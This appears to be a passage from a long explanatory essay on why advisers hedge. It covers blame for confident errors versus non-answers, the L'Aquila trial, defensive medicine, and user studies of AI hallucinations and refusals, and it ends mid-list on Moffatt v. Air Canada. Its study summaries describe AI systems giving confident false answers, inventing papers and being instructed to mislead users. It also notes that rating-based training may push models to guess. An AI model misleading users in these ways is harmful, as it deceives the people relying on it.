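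Whether a calibrated answer also benefits the pharmacist depends on how others react to an error that came with a warning. In the witness experiments, the witness who had admitted doubt lost no credibility for being wrong. If admitting doubt cut the pharmacist's expected blame from 12 to 4, the threshold would fall to 88%, and a pharmacist who was 90% sure would do better to answer. But if an employer counts every wrong answer alike, however it was worded, stating a percentage offers no protection and the pharmacist still does best by hedging.

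### When do confident errors deserve more blame?

In the example, *L* is eight times *N*. A false answer is often much more harmful than a non-answer because the asker may rely on it and stop looking. Sah and colleagues found that participants were less likely to pay for a check on a confident adviser than on an unconfident one.

*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who made decisions with advice from an AI. They were right 53% of the time after correct advice, 45% after wrong advice that sounded hesitant and 40% after wrong advice that sounded confident. They were about as sure of their decisions after confident wrong advice as after correct advice (63% in both cases). This is weak evidence that the AI's confidence made their decisions worse, because the different kinds of advice were given on different problems, and the effect of confidence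 fell just short of statistical significance.

A non-answer leaves the asker free to look elsewhere, which helps only if someone else can answer. If a customer can get a good second opinion within minutes, *N* might be only 0.05, and the pharmacist should answer only when more than 79% sure. For the only doctor on a ship, with a passenger who needs treatment that night, *N* might be 3. The threshold would then be 20%, so even a doubtful answer would be better than none. The doctor would therefore deserve more blame than the pharmacist for the same non-answer.

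If blame is proportional to harm, an adviser whose errors do eight times as much damage as non-answers should expect eight times as much blame for an error as for a non-answer. As long as credit for right answers is in proportion too, the adviser will answer exactly when the asker would want an answer. The pharmacist in the example expects 240 times as much blame for an error as for a non-answer, and this excess causes the hedging.

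There is a case for blaming wrong answers more than in proportion to the losses they cause. Many errors, such as a needless warning against combining paracetamol and ibuprofen, never come to light. If customers discover only one wrong answer in five, a pharmacist who expects proportionate blame for that one will worry too little about the other four. Some people also think doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm, so they would blame a wrong answer more than a vague one even if the asker lost equally from both.

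Heavier blame for errors can also discourage right answers, because advisers don't know in advance which of their answers are wrong. A pharmacist who stops answering questions at 90% confidence withholds nine right answers for every error she avoids. Blame is less likely to have this effect when it targets carelessness, such as failing to check the customer's record. Checking then protects the pharmacist better than hedging does, and it raises *p*, the chance that the answer is right, rather than the threshold for answering.

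### Moving the threshold doesn't add skill

Tetlock and Mellers explain the difference between skill and caution with signal detection theory, a method for analysing judgements made from ambiguous evidence. Their example is an analyst who has to decide which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. Countries with a weapons programme usually produce more suspicious evidence than countries without one, but a country that hides its programme carefully can look innocent, and an innocent country can look suspicious. Analysts will get some of these cases wrong, however much they want to be right.

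Forecasters can choose which mistakes to make by deciding how much evidence to require. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three equally skilled forecasters who require different amounts. To illustrate this with numbers, suppose that 100 countries have a weapons programme and 100 do not, that the amount of suspicious evidence follows a bell curve in each group, and that the two averages are two standard deviations apart. The table shows the resulting mistakes.

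| Evidence the forecaster requires | Programmes missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Moderate | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| A lot | 50 | 2 | 52 |

Analysts will move towards the top row if their agency punishes only missed programmes, and towards the bottom row if it punishes only false alarms. Neither policy will make them better at telling the countries apart, but better intelligence would. If it moved the two averages three standard deviations apart, a forecaster who set the threshold halfway between them would miss about 7 programmes and raise about 7 false alarms.

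When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the best threshold may not be the one that produces the fewest mistakes. Tetlock and Mellers mention US vice president Dick Cheney's reported view, before the invasion of Iraq, that even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much. Acting on a 1% chance makes sense only if missing a real threat is at least 99 times as bad as acting on a false one.

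Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, after the invasion of Iraq, for reporting weapons that turned out not to exist. The first case shows that people can condemn a failure to warn very harshly. Tetlock and Mellers note that the public has little patience with an agency that misses such an attack, even if 99% of its reports were right. But thousands of people died, and warning of attacks is one of an intelligence agency's main duties. Both could explain the reaction, so the case doesn't show that people judge omissions as harshly as acts.

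An adviser who becomes more cautious about answering replaces confident errors with non-answers but knows no more about the question. This may help the asker if the adviser was too bold before, but an employer can't conclude from fewer errors alone that the advice has improved. Accountability can also make people think harder, as it did in Tetlock and Kim's experiment on predicting personalities, and only that kind of improvement reduces errors without losing right answers.

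### Being wrong in company

An adviser who fears blame can also repeat what everyone else says. In a 1990 economic model, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments even when their own information points the other way. A manager who loses money alone looks incompetent, but a shared loss may be bad luck, since the same evidence can mislead even skilled managers.

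In the threshold formula, an error brings less blame if other advisers would have made it too. Suppose the pharmacist expects blame of 12 for a mistake nobody else would have made, but only 2 for one that most pharmacists would have made. To give a definite answer, the pharmacist must then be 96% sure when contradicting the profession but only 78% sure when agreeing with it. Fear of blame would make this pharmacist vague about unusual views and fairly bold about common ones. If the common view is wrong, many advisers will confidently repeat the same error, and a customer who asks for a second opinion will hear it again.

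### Do intelligence analysts play safe?

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied real predictions by professionals who had to defend their work. Fifteen analysts in a Canadian government unit wrote reports on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the reports gave a numerical probability for most forecasts. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the unit later established what had happened.

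The analysts did very well. Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. But they were less sure than they should have been. The researchers moved nearly every forecast one step further from 50% on the unit's scale, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

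The analysts were especially underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. The threshold model would predict this if the analysts expected more blame for errors on important subjects. Mandel and Barnes suggest accountability as one explanation. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers across government, whereas the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research, who were overconfident, knew their forecasts would stay anonymous.

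Other explanations are plausible. In Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, Mandel and Barnes point out that people who are nearly always right have little room to be overconfident. But this can't easily explain why underconfidence was greater on the harder questions. The unit's scale also had no step between 90% and 100%, so an analyst who was 97% sure and didn't want to claim certainty had to give a figure that looked underconfident. Managers and colleagues also reviewed the forecasts, and a group may settle on a milder figure than any member would have chosen, even if nobody fears blame.

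Readers might also have needed the caution. Mandel and Barnes think overconfidence usually does more damage than underconfidence in intelligence work. If so, some of an analyst's reluctance to commit could reflect the harm a wrong forecast would do to the government, and not just to the analyst.

The strongest evidence that analysts weren't simply playing safe is that few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, where an analyst who only wanted to avoid being wrong would have put many. But analysts could also avoid commitment by being vague. About 16% of the forecasts that should have had a number didn't get one, because they used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to translate. A fifth of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. Together, these two groups made up about a third of the 2,315 forecasts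 that the unit had made without conditions. Mandel and Barnes excluded both groups, the forecasts closest to vague non-answers, from the main analysis.

The researchers checked whether the missing forecasts could have hidden poor accuracy. Treating every "could" and "might" as 50% raised the Brier score to only 0.097, which is still very good. This answers doubts about the analysts' skill, but it doesn't explain why they chose those words. Some events are hard to define in advance, and some evidence supports nothing stronger than "might".

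*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* also found underconfidence. This follow-up had 3,622 forecasts, of which the researchers could grade 2,013. They found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their subjects were easy.

Employers' warnings against overconfidence might make excessive hedging worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that American agencies train analysts to beware of overconfidence while almost ignoring underconfidence. Analysts who were already too cautious would respond by expressing even more uncertainty, and decision-makers would learn less from their reports. An agency can avoid this by measuring which way its analysts err before trying to correct them.

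### What did the L'Aquila courts punish?

In early 2009, months of small tremors worried people around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, and a local technician was predicting a major earthquake. On 31 March, the government's Major Risks Commission met to assess the danger. According to Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* (2014), its scientists advised that a large earthquake was possible but unlikely.

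Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, gave the public a much more definite message. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, he said that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy, a theory most seismologists reject. He also encouraged people to relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

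Trial judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and the six scientists of manslaughter because he thought their reassurance had persuaded people to stay indoors. Some residents had been in the habit of going outside after tremors, and Billi linked 29 deaths to the reassuring message. He sentenced all seven to six years in prison, pending appeal. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, according to Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L’Aquila earthquake trial* (2013). Prosecutors hadn't accused anyone of failing to predict it, although many early reports gave that impression.

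In November 2014, an appeal court cleared the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. It upheld his conviction for 13 of the deaths and acquitted him of the other 16 (*Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, Scientific American). *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the court blamed him alone for the reassurances. Italy's highest court upheld the scientists' acquittals and De Bernardinis's reduced sentence in November 2015.

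The final result fits the idea that confident errors draw more blame than cautious statements, and the argument that such errors can deserve it. De Bernardinis had said there was no danger, while the scientists had said that a large earthquake was unlikely. His statement was worse than a non-answer because it persuaded residents to abandon their usual precaution, and some of them would have survived if he had said nothing.

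Other differences between the defendants could explain the outcome just as well. De Bernardinis spoke to the public, while the scientists mainly advised the government. The reason he gave for his reassurance contradicted mainstream science. The scientists' lawyers also argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the meeting and what residents did.

In the original verdict, however, Billi treated vagueness and silence as failures of duty and punished them as severely as the false reassurance. He called the experts' analysis "superficial, approximate and generic", and held the scientists responsible partly because they hadn't challenged the theory about energy. They were eventually acquitted, but only after more than three years under a manslaughter charge or conviction. An expert wording a future warning would have reason to consider the trial as well as the acquittal.

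The acquittal also didn't settle whether the scientists had given good advice. The appeal judges saw no reason to believe that the tremors had made a major earthquake more likely. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist, told Cartlidge that this was scientifically false. In Mulargia's view, about 99 swarms of tremors in 100 don't lead to a major earthquake, but a swarm is still an important warning sign. "Unlikely" and "a 1% chance" would both be accurate, but the percentage would have helped residents more in deciding whether to sleep outside. In Physics World's *L’Aquila verdict quashed*, Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey agreed with the acquittals but thought scientists should also take responsibility for making uncertain information useful.

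### Too many warnings

Officials who can be punished for failing to warn may raise false alarms to protect themselves. On 31 January 2013, three months after the L'Aquila convictions, tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany led a mayor to evacuate a town centre. The alarm spread to nearby towns, and officials advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or emergency shelters, but no major earthquake came. In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, the head of the civil protection department blamed the L'Aquila verdict. His spokesperson said that scientists who put the risk between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they believed it was closer to zero.

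The spokesperson was describing other people's motives, and one evacuation can have several causes. Stefano Gresta, the president of Italy's geophysics institute, agreed that the convictions had affected scientists, but he also thought officials had garbled the message in passing it on. A council's tweet advising people to sleep away from home caused much of the alarm. The area had also suffered a major earthquake in 1920, and one mother told the BBC that she and her husband would probably have ignored the advice if they hadn't had children to protect.

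*The dark side of risk and crisis communication* (Scolobig, 2015) reports that the share of Italian weather, flood and landslide alerts that proved false rose from 37% to 65% between 2006 and 2009. Several researchers attribute this to a growing number of prosecutions. They argue that managers stopped relying on their own judgement and issued an alert whenever a measurement passed an automatic threshold. Following a procedure protects the manager, but people who have experienced many false alarms tend to respond less to the next alert.

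The L'Aquila trial can't have caused that rise, because it began in 2011. Earlier cases might have, but the figures don't include a comparison with places where officials faced no prosecutions. New automatic systems could also produce more false alerts by themselves, even if managers adopted them only because they seemed more scientific.

The fear of being punished for failing to act was realistic, however. In 2013, the former mayor of Sarno, in southern Italy, received a five-year prison sentence for failing to order an evacuation in 1998, when landslides killed 159 people in four towns. In France, a storm in 2010 broke through the sea walls at La Faute-sur-Mer and killed 29 people. A court first sentenced the town's mayor to four years. According to a United Nations report cited by Scolobig, the authorities had hidden the flood risk so that developers could build more than 200 homes.

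The two mayors' cases show why a vague statement can be dangerous for someone whose job is to warn. Their sentences don't show that courts treat every omission as harshly as an act, because both mayors had a public duty to protect residents, and hiding a risk is itself an act. In Sarno, lawyers also argued over whether the mayor had reassured people.

A court can influence how readily officials sound the alarm by deciding what they should have foreseen. In the Sarno case, Italy's highest court held that a responsible official should imagine the most destructive outcome possible. Domenico Notaro, a legal scholar writing in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), welcomes the court's retreat from that standard in the L'Aquila case. But he thinks the court still holds officials responsible for possibilities that science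 can neither confirm nor rule out, and that this pushes them towards extreme caution. An official who had to prepare for everything nobody can rule out would have to sound the alarm over almost every tremor.

### Do doctors order tests to avoid being sued?

In defensive medicine, doctors order tests or treatments mainly because they fear a malpractice claim. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied it in the US military's health system. Serving personnel can't sue over care from military doctors on a base, but their families can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital.

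The researchers examined records for nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Serving personnel could sue only over care they received off base, but military and civilian hospitals also differ in other ways. The researchers estimated those other differences using family members and retirees, who could sue in both places. They also studied base hospital closures, which moved many serving patients to places where they could sue.

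NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, and that those patients had 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients did worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions. The study's two methods gave similar results.

This is the best evidence from any of the three professions that fear of blame changes what people do, because the law created the comparison. But military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried, and serving personnel are healthier than most patients, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. Frakes and Gruber (2019) call the evidence "suggestive". Some of the extra tests may also have had benefits that wouldn't appear in figures for deaths and readmissions, such as relieving a patient's worry.

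Defensive doctors protect themselves by ordering more tests, because they expect more blame for missing a disease than for testing unnecessarily. An extra test can serve the same purpose as a hedge. It lets the doctor put off committing to a diagnosis, and the patient or insurer pays for the delay.

Radiologists can hedge in the more familiar way, through the wording of their reports. In *Let's trim those overgrown hedges*, published in Applied Radiology, a radiologist complains that trainees memorise stock phrases that make their reports less useful. The radiologist acknowledges that hedging eases the fear of a malpractice claim and leaves the referring doctor to make the diagnosis. This is almost exactly the pharmacist's incentive, although it is one professional's account of colleagues' behaviour.

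Radiologists may also hedge because they haven't been told enough. AuntMinnie's *Lack of exam reason increases radiologist hedging* describes how University of Chicago researchers analysed more than 44,000 reports and found more hedging when the referring doctor had given no meaningful reason for the examination. A shadow on a lung scan is harder to interpret if nobody has mentioned that the patient has a fever. In those cases, a more informative request would reduce hedging more than protection from lawsuits would.

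Radiologists tend to be underconfident when they use words like "possibly" but overconfident when they write "very likely", according to Zewe, in *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*. If they chose all their wording out of fear of being wrong, the findings they called "very likely" should have been correct more often than the phrase suggests.

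## Do AI users prefer a wrong answer to no answer?

Users tend to be more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal, at least until they learn it is wrong. This need not contradict the idea that people blame confident errors more than non-answers, because satisfaction and blame are different reactions.

### Rating true answers, false answers and refusals

The most direct comparison comes from Nahar and colleagues. In February 2026, they showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with an AI's reply to each question. The questions covered subjects such as health, law and finance, and came from TruthfulQA, a collection that tests whether AI models repeat common human misconceptions. One question was whether American lawyers can lie on a client's behalf. The true answer was that strict ethical rules forbid it, and the false answer was that lawyers "can sometimes bend the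 truth to protect their clients".

To produce the hallucinations, the researchers had AI models change important details in a true answer while keeping it believable. All the answers were two short sentences long, so the hallucinations could not be identified by length.

One group of participants saw nine true answers and nine false ones. Two groups saw two refusals among their 18 replies, and two saw four. In each pair, one group saw refusals that came with a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

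| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, reason given | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, reason given | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. Satisfaction fell more from false answers to refusals than from true answers to false ones. Giving a reason for refusing clearly raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps people will excuse one gap in an AI's knowledge if it gives a reason, but not repeated gaps.

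A developer who cared only about these ratings would never let a model refuse. Even the group that liked refusals best gave them 1.91, compared with 2.99 for a wrong guess and 3.77 for a right one. Developers use people's ratings to train models, and Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach models to guess.

### Did participants know which answers were false?

The researchers told participants that the study was about how well people can judge the accuracy of AI-generated texts. They didn't mention until the end that they had made some answers false on purpose. Participants therefore had a reason to look for mistakes but didn't find out during the session whether they had spotted one.

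Participants could tell true answers from false ones to some extent. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 and false ones at about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues reason that a failure to notice errors can't fully explain why false answers satisfied people more than refusals did.

But a rating of 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so participants must often have been unsure or fooled. The averages don't show how satisfied people were with answers they felt certain were false, and those answers might have scored no better than a refusal. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer an answer that may be wrong to no answer, but much weaker evidence that they would choose an answer they knew to be wrong.

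The task may also have made refusals look worse than they would in ordinary use, because participants were there to judge the accuracy of answers and a refusal gave them nothing to judge. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they would rather get some answer from an AI than none at all. Although they had given refusals very low marks, their average response was neutral, at 3.0 out of 5.

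The refusals were also blunt and honest, unlike an empty hedge. The researchers left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion, where an AI might be especially likely to list different opinions instead of answering. Users might be happier with "It's a complex issue, and people see it differently" than with a refusal, because it sounds like an answer and listeners often fail to notice when a question is dodged. Or they might like it less, because it takes longer to read and is no more useful.

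### Disliking a refusal without disliking the AI

Participants' low opinion of individual refusals didn't carry over to the AI as a whole. At the end of the session, all five groups rated it similarly on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, even though some groups had seen four refusals and others none.

People who strongly dislike uncertainty were an exception. They rated the AI that never refused to answer about 3.6 out of 5 and the ones that sometimes refused about 3.2. They were also worse than other participants at telling true answers from false ones.

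Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people considered an AI's answers more credible when it sometimes refused to answer, even though refusing could suggest that it answered only when it was sure. But the AIs that refused in their experiment were no more accurate when they did answer. The researchers had made room for refusals by removing equal numbers of true and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. People might trust an AI more if it refused mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong, especially if they could check its answers.

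An older experiment also found that declining to answer did not damage a system's reputation. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether phrases written by shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. Software offered suggestions, which the researchers secretly controlled. Twenty of the 30 phrases were clear, and the software always got those right. The other ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". For these, the software gave each of three groups a different kind of help. The researchers analysed the responses of 108 people.

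| Suggestions on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on those phrases | Software's competence (out of 7) | Software's trustworthiness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| None | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Always wrong | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Participants thought equally well of all three versions, although one version had badly misled its users. Nobody told participants which suggestions were wrong, and more than half of the misled group said the suggestions hadn't influenced them.

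Compared with no suggestion, a right one raised participants' accuracy by 7 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 27. By the threshold formula, these figures suggest that such software should answer only when it is more than about 79% sure (27 ÷ 34). The satisfaction ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected would favour answering every time, so users' immediate satisfaction is a poor guide to how often an AI should answer.

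The 79% figure is rough, because the 7-point gain from right suggestions could be due to chance. It also applies to people who can do fairly well on their own. Someone who knows nothing about a drug interaction is less able to work out the answer alone when an AI declines to give one.

### Do hedges help users catch mistakes?

An unsure AI can also give an answer and say that it has doubts. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A person described a puzzle piece, and an AI had to find it among many similar ones and place it on a board that the person couldn't see. The AI chose the right piece about 36% of the time. The researchers asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to imagine giving the instructions and to decide whether to accept each move.

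| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the AI seemed unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A description helped because they could compare it with the instruction. The researchers knew which moves were wrong and added hedges to some of them. Participants accepted 59% of those moves with the description alone and 34% with the hedge added. They still accepted most of the right moves and could tell right from wrong about as well as people who saw the board.

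A real AI doesn't have the researchers' answer key, so in the more realistic version, the hedges depended on how uncertain the model had seemed when the researchers separately asked it which piece was meant. It hedged on 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Hedging at random would have done almost as well, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong.

The misplaced hedges reduced acceptance of the 13 right moves from 87% to 49%, though that is a small number of moves, and Poelitz and colleagues didn't test whether the drop could be due to chance. Acceptance of the 29 wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the AI made a wrong move without hedging, participants accepted it slightly more often than they had when the AI never hedged (62% against 56%). Some may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the move was safe.

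A hedge is therefore useful if it separates doubtful answers from reliable ones. An AI that hedged every answer to avoid criticism would cast doubt on its right answers too. In the study, the model's uncertainty was a weak guide to its mistakes, and two newer models did little better. Later models may be better at recognising their own errors, and a factual question may be easier to judge than a set of similar-looking puzzle pieces.

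Developers may also worry that useful hedges will lower their ratings. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with replies when they thought the AI was more confident. This was only a correlation, though, and people might assume that an AI is confident because they like its answer.

### What happens when users learn that an answer was false?

In most of these experiments, participants never found out which answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who found out with people who didn't. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. For most participants, the adviser was an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, some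 advisers were always right and others were always wrong.

A record of false answers reduced the AI's influence only when participants knew about it. Over the series of experiments, participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

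In the first experiment, all 123 students received feedback. An AI that had given four wrong answers in a row still persuaded 61% of its users to change their answer to a fifth question, which they had been unsure about. An AI that had been right every time persuaded 95%.

The students also rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 4.1 to the AI that had always been right in the first four discussions, 2.5 to the one that had always been wrong, and 3.9 to a third that had been right half the time. Students noticed that the third AI made more mistakes than the reliable one, but they were almost as willing to rely on it. People may remain willing to rely on an AI that they know has made quite a few errors if it is also often right.

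People who already trust chatbots are at more risk when nobody corrects a wrong answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment on searching for information in which people with more trust in chatbots got better results when the chatbot was right and worse results when it was wrong.

Trust also depends on who reveals the mistake. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly AI companion that made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, participants learned the truth from Drew, a webpage or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry. All three corrections were equally effective at changing people's beliefs. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when Drew made the correction and 4.8 when the webpage or Dr. Kerry did.

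Participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. One wrote that people who correct their mistakes "will always earn more of my respect and trust". Sen and Lee conclude that Drew protected its credibility by correcting itself. But they didn't measure trust before the mistake or include a version of Drew that made no mistake, so the experiment can't show how much trust Drew lost through the error. It does show that an AI can lose less trust by admitting an error than by leaving someone else to expose it.

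An apology may help too. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot making a mistake. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong. When the chatbot had invented a research paper, they regarded the mistake as serious but had no clear favourite among the apologies. Alice always noticed the problem in time and the chatbot always fixed it, so the study didn't test how people react to an error that has already done damage.

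Outside the laboratory, users report different reactions to hallucinations. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Among the 187 who used AI models, 49% said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

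Some people whose trust didn't change had been sceptical from the start. Others trusted AI models only when little depended on the answer. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," one person wrote, but put their trust at 70–80% when the information had to be correct. This suggests people might judge a false answer about a film very differently from one about a medicine.

The exact percentages deserve caution because Ryser and colleagues recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email, and because some participants lost trust only when they saw the survey's example of a hallucination. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given now made them "feel insecure". Learning that AI models make things up can shock people who have never noticed an error.

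### Do dissatisfied users also blame the AI?

A customer who takes warfarin might give five stars to an AI that says ibuprofen is safe and one star to an AI that refuses to answer. The false answer would score higher in ratings collected straight after the replies, but after a serious bleed, people would probably blame the AI that gave it.

Nahar and colleagues collected their ratings right after each reply. Their participants didn't act on the false answers, and nobody was harmed, so the result doesn't show whether people blame confident errors heavily or very little. Jones and colleagues came closer to testing blame because their participants learned that they had received bad advice, but the only consequence was a wrong answer to a quiz question.

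People usually blame someone more for misleading them on purpose than for an honest mistake. Students also rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were accidental and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. For the adviser that was always wrong, they rated both explanations almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The researchers had told it to argue for false answers. Users who see repeated errors may therefore suspect bad intentions, even when an AI is simply mistaken. The instructions didn't say that the adviser was an AI, so some students may have been judging what they thought was a person.

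In one of their final questions, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate whether it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information. The average was 4.1 out of 5, which could mean either strong agreement or strong disagreement. The researchers label the question as reverse-coded, meaning that high and low scores swap places, but don't make clear whether they had already swapped them. The same participants had been least satisfied with refusals, so if the score does mean agreement, people can think that a refusal was the right thing to do and still dislike receiving one.

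Sen and Lee cite research in which users blamed an AI less when a bad outcome seemed beyond its control. Users may also blame the company that built the AI, or themselves for not checking its output. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and more than half reported mistakes at work because they had relied on it too much. An employee who sends a client a false figure from a chatbot may be angry with the chatbot, but the client will probably blame the employee.

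## Why can one wrong AI answer draw more public blame than many unhelpful ones?

One wrong answer from an AI can probably draw more public blame than thousands of unhelpful ones, mainly because people can notice, prove and report it more easily. The evidence is indirect. Court cases and news stories fit this idea, but they cover only failures that somebody sued over or wrote about. Experiments on robots complicate the idea, because people sometimes blame a machine more for doing nothing than for acting.

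Public blame here means blame from observers, such as journalists, jurors and investors, not from dissatisfied users. Observers judge an answer someone else received, usually after learning it was false.

### What makes a false answer easier to blame?

Observers can check a false answer. If a chatbot tells someone who takes warfarin that ibuprofen is safe, a screenshot and the leaflet in the packet are enough to prove the mistake. If it says "Everyone is different" instead, a screenshot proves only that it wasn't much help, and observers have to work out what it left out.

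People seem to find missing information harder to spot than invented information. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants an AI's reasons for judging some conduct acceptable or unacceptable, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The share who said yes was 66% when the AI had invented a detail, 39% when it had skipped an important step, and 16% when the reasoning was sound. Invented details also reduced trust more, to 2.2 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for missing steps and 3.2 for sound reasoning. These results apply better to a fluent hedge than to a plain refusal, which is much easier to notice than a gap in an argument.

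A false answer is also more likely than an unhelpful one to have an identifiable victim. In a 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more money to help one named hungry child than to help millions described in statistics. The effect may be weak, since Lee and Feeley reviewed 41 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05. It also concerns generosity, and sympathy for a victim doesn't necessarily lead to anger at whoever caused the harm.

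Harm is also easier to trace to a wrong answer than to a vague one, because after a vague answer observers would have to work out what the person would have done with a better one.

Unhelpful answers can do a lot of harm in total while doing little to any one person. If a chatbot wastes five minutes of a million people's time, they lose about nine and a half years between them, but none of them has much reason to complain. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found that wasted time also gets little attention in research on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They analysed posts on the discussion site Reddit and surveyed 73 experienced users. Agents that used up time without making progress were among the failures users had experienced most, but had attracted the least research. Leaks of sensitive information were the failure that the fewest users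 had experienced, yet they were one of only three kinds, out of 23, with an established research community. Researchers may reasonably concentrate on leaks because a single leak can do great damage, but their attention is a poor guide to how often each failure happens.

Observers may overreact to a single error partly because they rarely hear how many answers were right. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day with 99.9% accuracy still gives 1,000 false answers a day, and a journalist can write a story about any one of them. The reaction can also spread to other systems, since *The AI Double Standard* (2024) argues that people judge all AIs by what one of them does. When people see a longer record, though, they can take it into account, as Jones and colleagues' students did with the AI that was right half the time.

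Some evidence suggests that false answers stand out in users' memories. When Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, the faults they mentioned most from their own use were inaccuracy and intrusiveness, with six mentions each. General poor performance, which included failing to meet the user's needs, got three. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study of apologies, participants named an invented article as the mistake most likely to make them stop using a chatbot. These numbers are small, and people also complained about AI that kept appearing uninvited, not only about false statements.

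### What can someone sue over?

The law widens the difference between the two failures, because several kinds of legal claim require a false or misleading statement. The clearest example is a small dispute over an airline fare. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

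In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- Relying on it caused a loss.

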